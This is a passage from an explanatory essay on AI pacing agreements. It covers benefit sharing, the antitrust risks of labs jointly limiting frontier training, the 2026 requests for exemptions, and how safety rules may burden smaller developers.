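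The GovAI report gives five reasons why benefit sharing might disappoint. It may be unnecessary because markets already spread AI widely, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available in most countries. The parties may want such different things that they can't agree. Sharing may spread dangerous capabilities or speed up the race. Leading states may refuse to share what gives them an advantage. They may also threaten to cut off weaker states' access unless those states make unrelated concessions.

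If anyone can already buy access to a model, that access is a weak reward for promising not to build one. The holder has to offer more than the market does, such as lower prices, guaranteed supply or earlier access to defensive tools. The alternative is to withhold ordinary access from countries that don't sign, which comes close to the coercion Dennis and colleagues warn about.

They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as paying for internet infrastructure and for applications in health or education. Such help is needed, since only 17% of the targets for the UN's development goals were on track when they wrote. But it would do little to compensate a country like South Korea, which has good infrastructure and wants its own AI companies.

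### When restraint looks like a cartel

If laboratories A, B and C agreed among themselves to the ceiling of 50 units, they might be breaking the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement would cut the three companies' combined training by a third, which could resemble the conduct of a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to fix prices or limit supply.

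American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few types, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

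Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by individual states that federal officials can't stop.

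The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if all the companies sign a contract. A middle version, in which each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. Firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

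Some antitrust lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories made things harder for themselves by asking to slow down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise predicts that a court would be more lenient with companies that invest together in safety research and each set their own timetable. That would be safer legally, but each laboratory would have much less assurance that its rivals had slowed down.

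A shared safety standard can also cause legal trouble. As Clubic recounts, the European Commission fined carmakers around $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI laboratories could probably avoid this by treating their standard as a minimum that each company is free to exceed. An American antitrust exemption would not protect them in Europe.

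### The exemptions that companies sought in 2026

In September, Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limiting the pace of AI. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Both men may be right, since talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to train less.

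Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he suggested that existing law already left room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Officials had not offered one by then.

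New guidance would at least fill a gap. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral found that the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026. A 2014 policy statement does allow companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but according to Mondaq, it probably doesn't settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

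Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, made a narrower proposal, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, says the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in that bill earlier in the year. As Bloomberg describes it, the proposal would protect warnings about dangers but not an agreement to limit training.

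Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Companies that obey the law aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. In June, he considered this the least likely option in the near term. By November, Amodei was also emphasising legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would include outside audits, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules for pacing the frontier.

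### How leaders' rules can burden smaller developers

A law would remove the cartel problem, but the leading companies would still try to influence what it required. The Indian Express reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Clubic reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel. According to Fortune (2026), he also warned that a federal agency to approve AI models would create long queues and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

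The simplest way for a rule to favour large companies is to impose a fixed cost. If every developer needs a yearly audit that costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on the audit, while one with $20 million spends 10%. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic manufacturers can't enter the market. It especially criticises Amodei's support for letting the government block models that fail independent tests, which it treats as a restriction on open-source developers.

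Companies can also gain from setting the technical standard. aicentral points out that a laboratory that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influences when its competitors can release theirs. This is a good reason for outside experts to set the thresholds, even if the laboratories supply most of the evidence.

Amodei's defenders can answer that pacing does the reverse. A post on X, apparently by Amodei and archived by The Code, argues that pacing would slow only the best models and leave those catching up unconstrained. Pacing would therefore hurt the leading laboratories and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

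Both sides have a point, because they are describing different rules. A limit on only the most capable models burdens the leading developers most, as the common ceiling did in the example, while a requirement to test and license every model burdens small developers most. State laws such as California's reduce the burden on small developers by exempting smaller training runs and by excusing companies with less revenue from some duties.

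Similar exemptions would make a limit on capability ineffective, so a government could apply that limit to all developers and make those that hold dangerous frontier AI pay for the tests. If tests cost $2 million for each of thirty smaller developers, the total would be $60 million, or $20 million for each of three developers that hold such AI.
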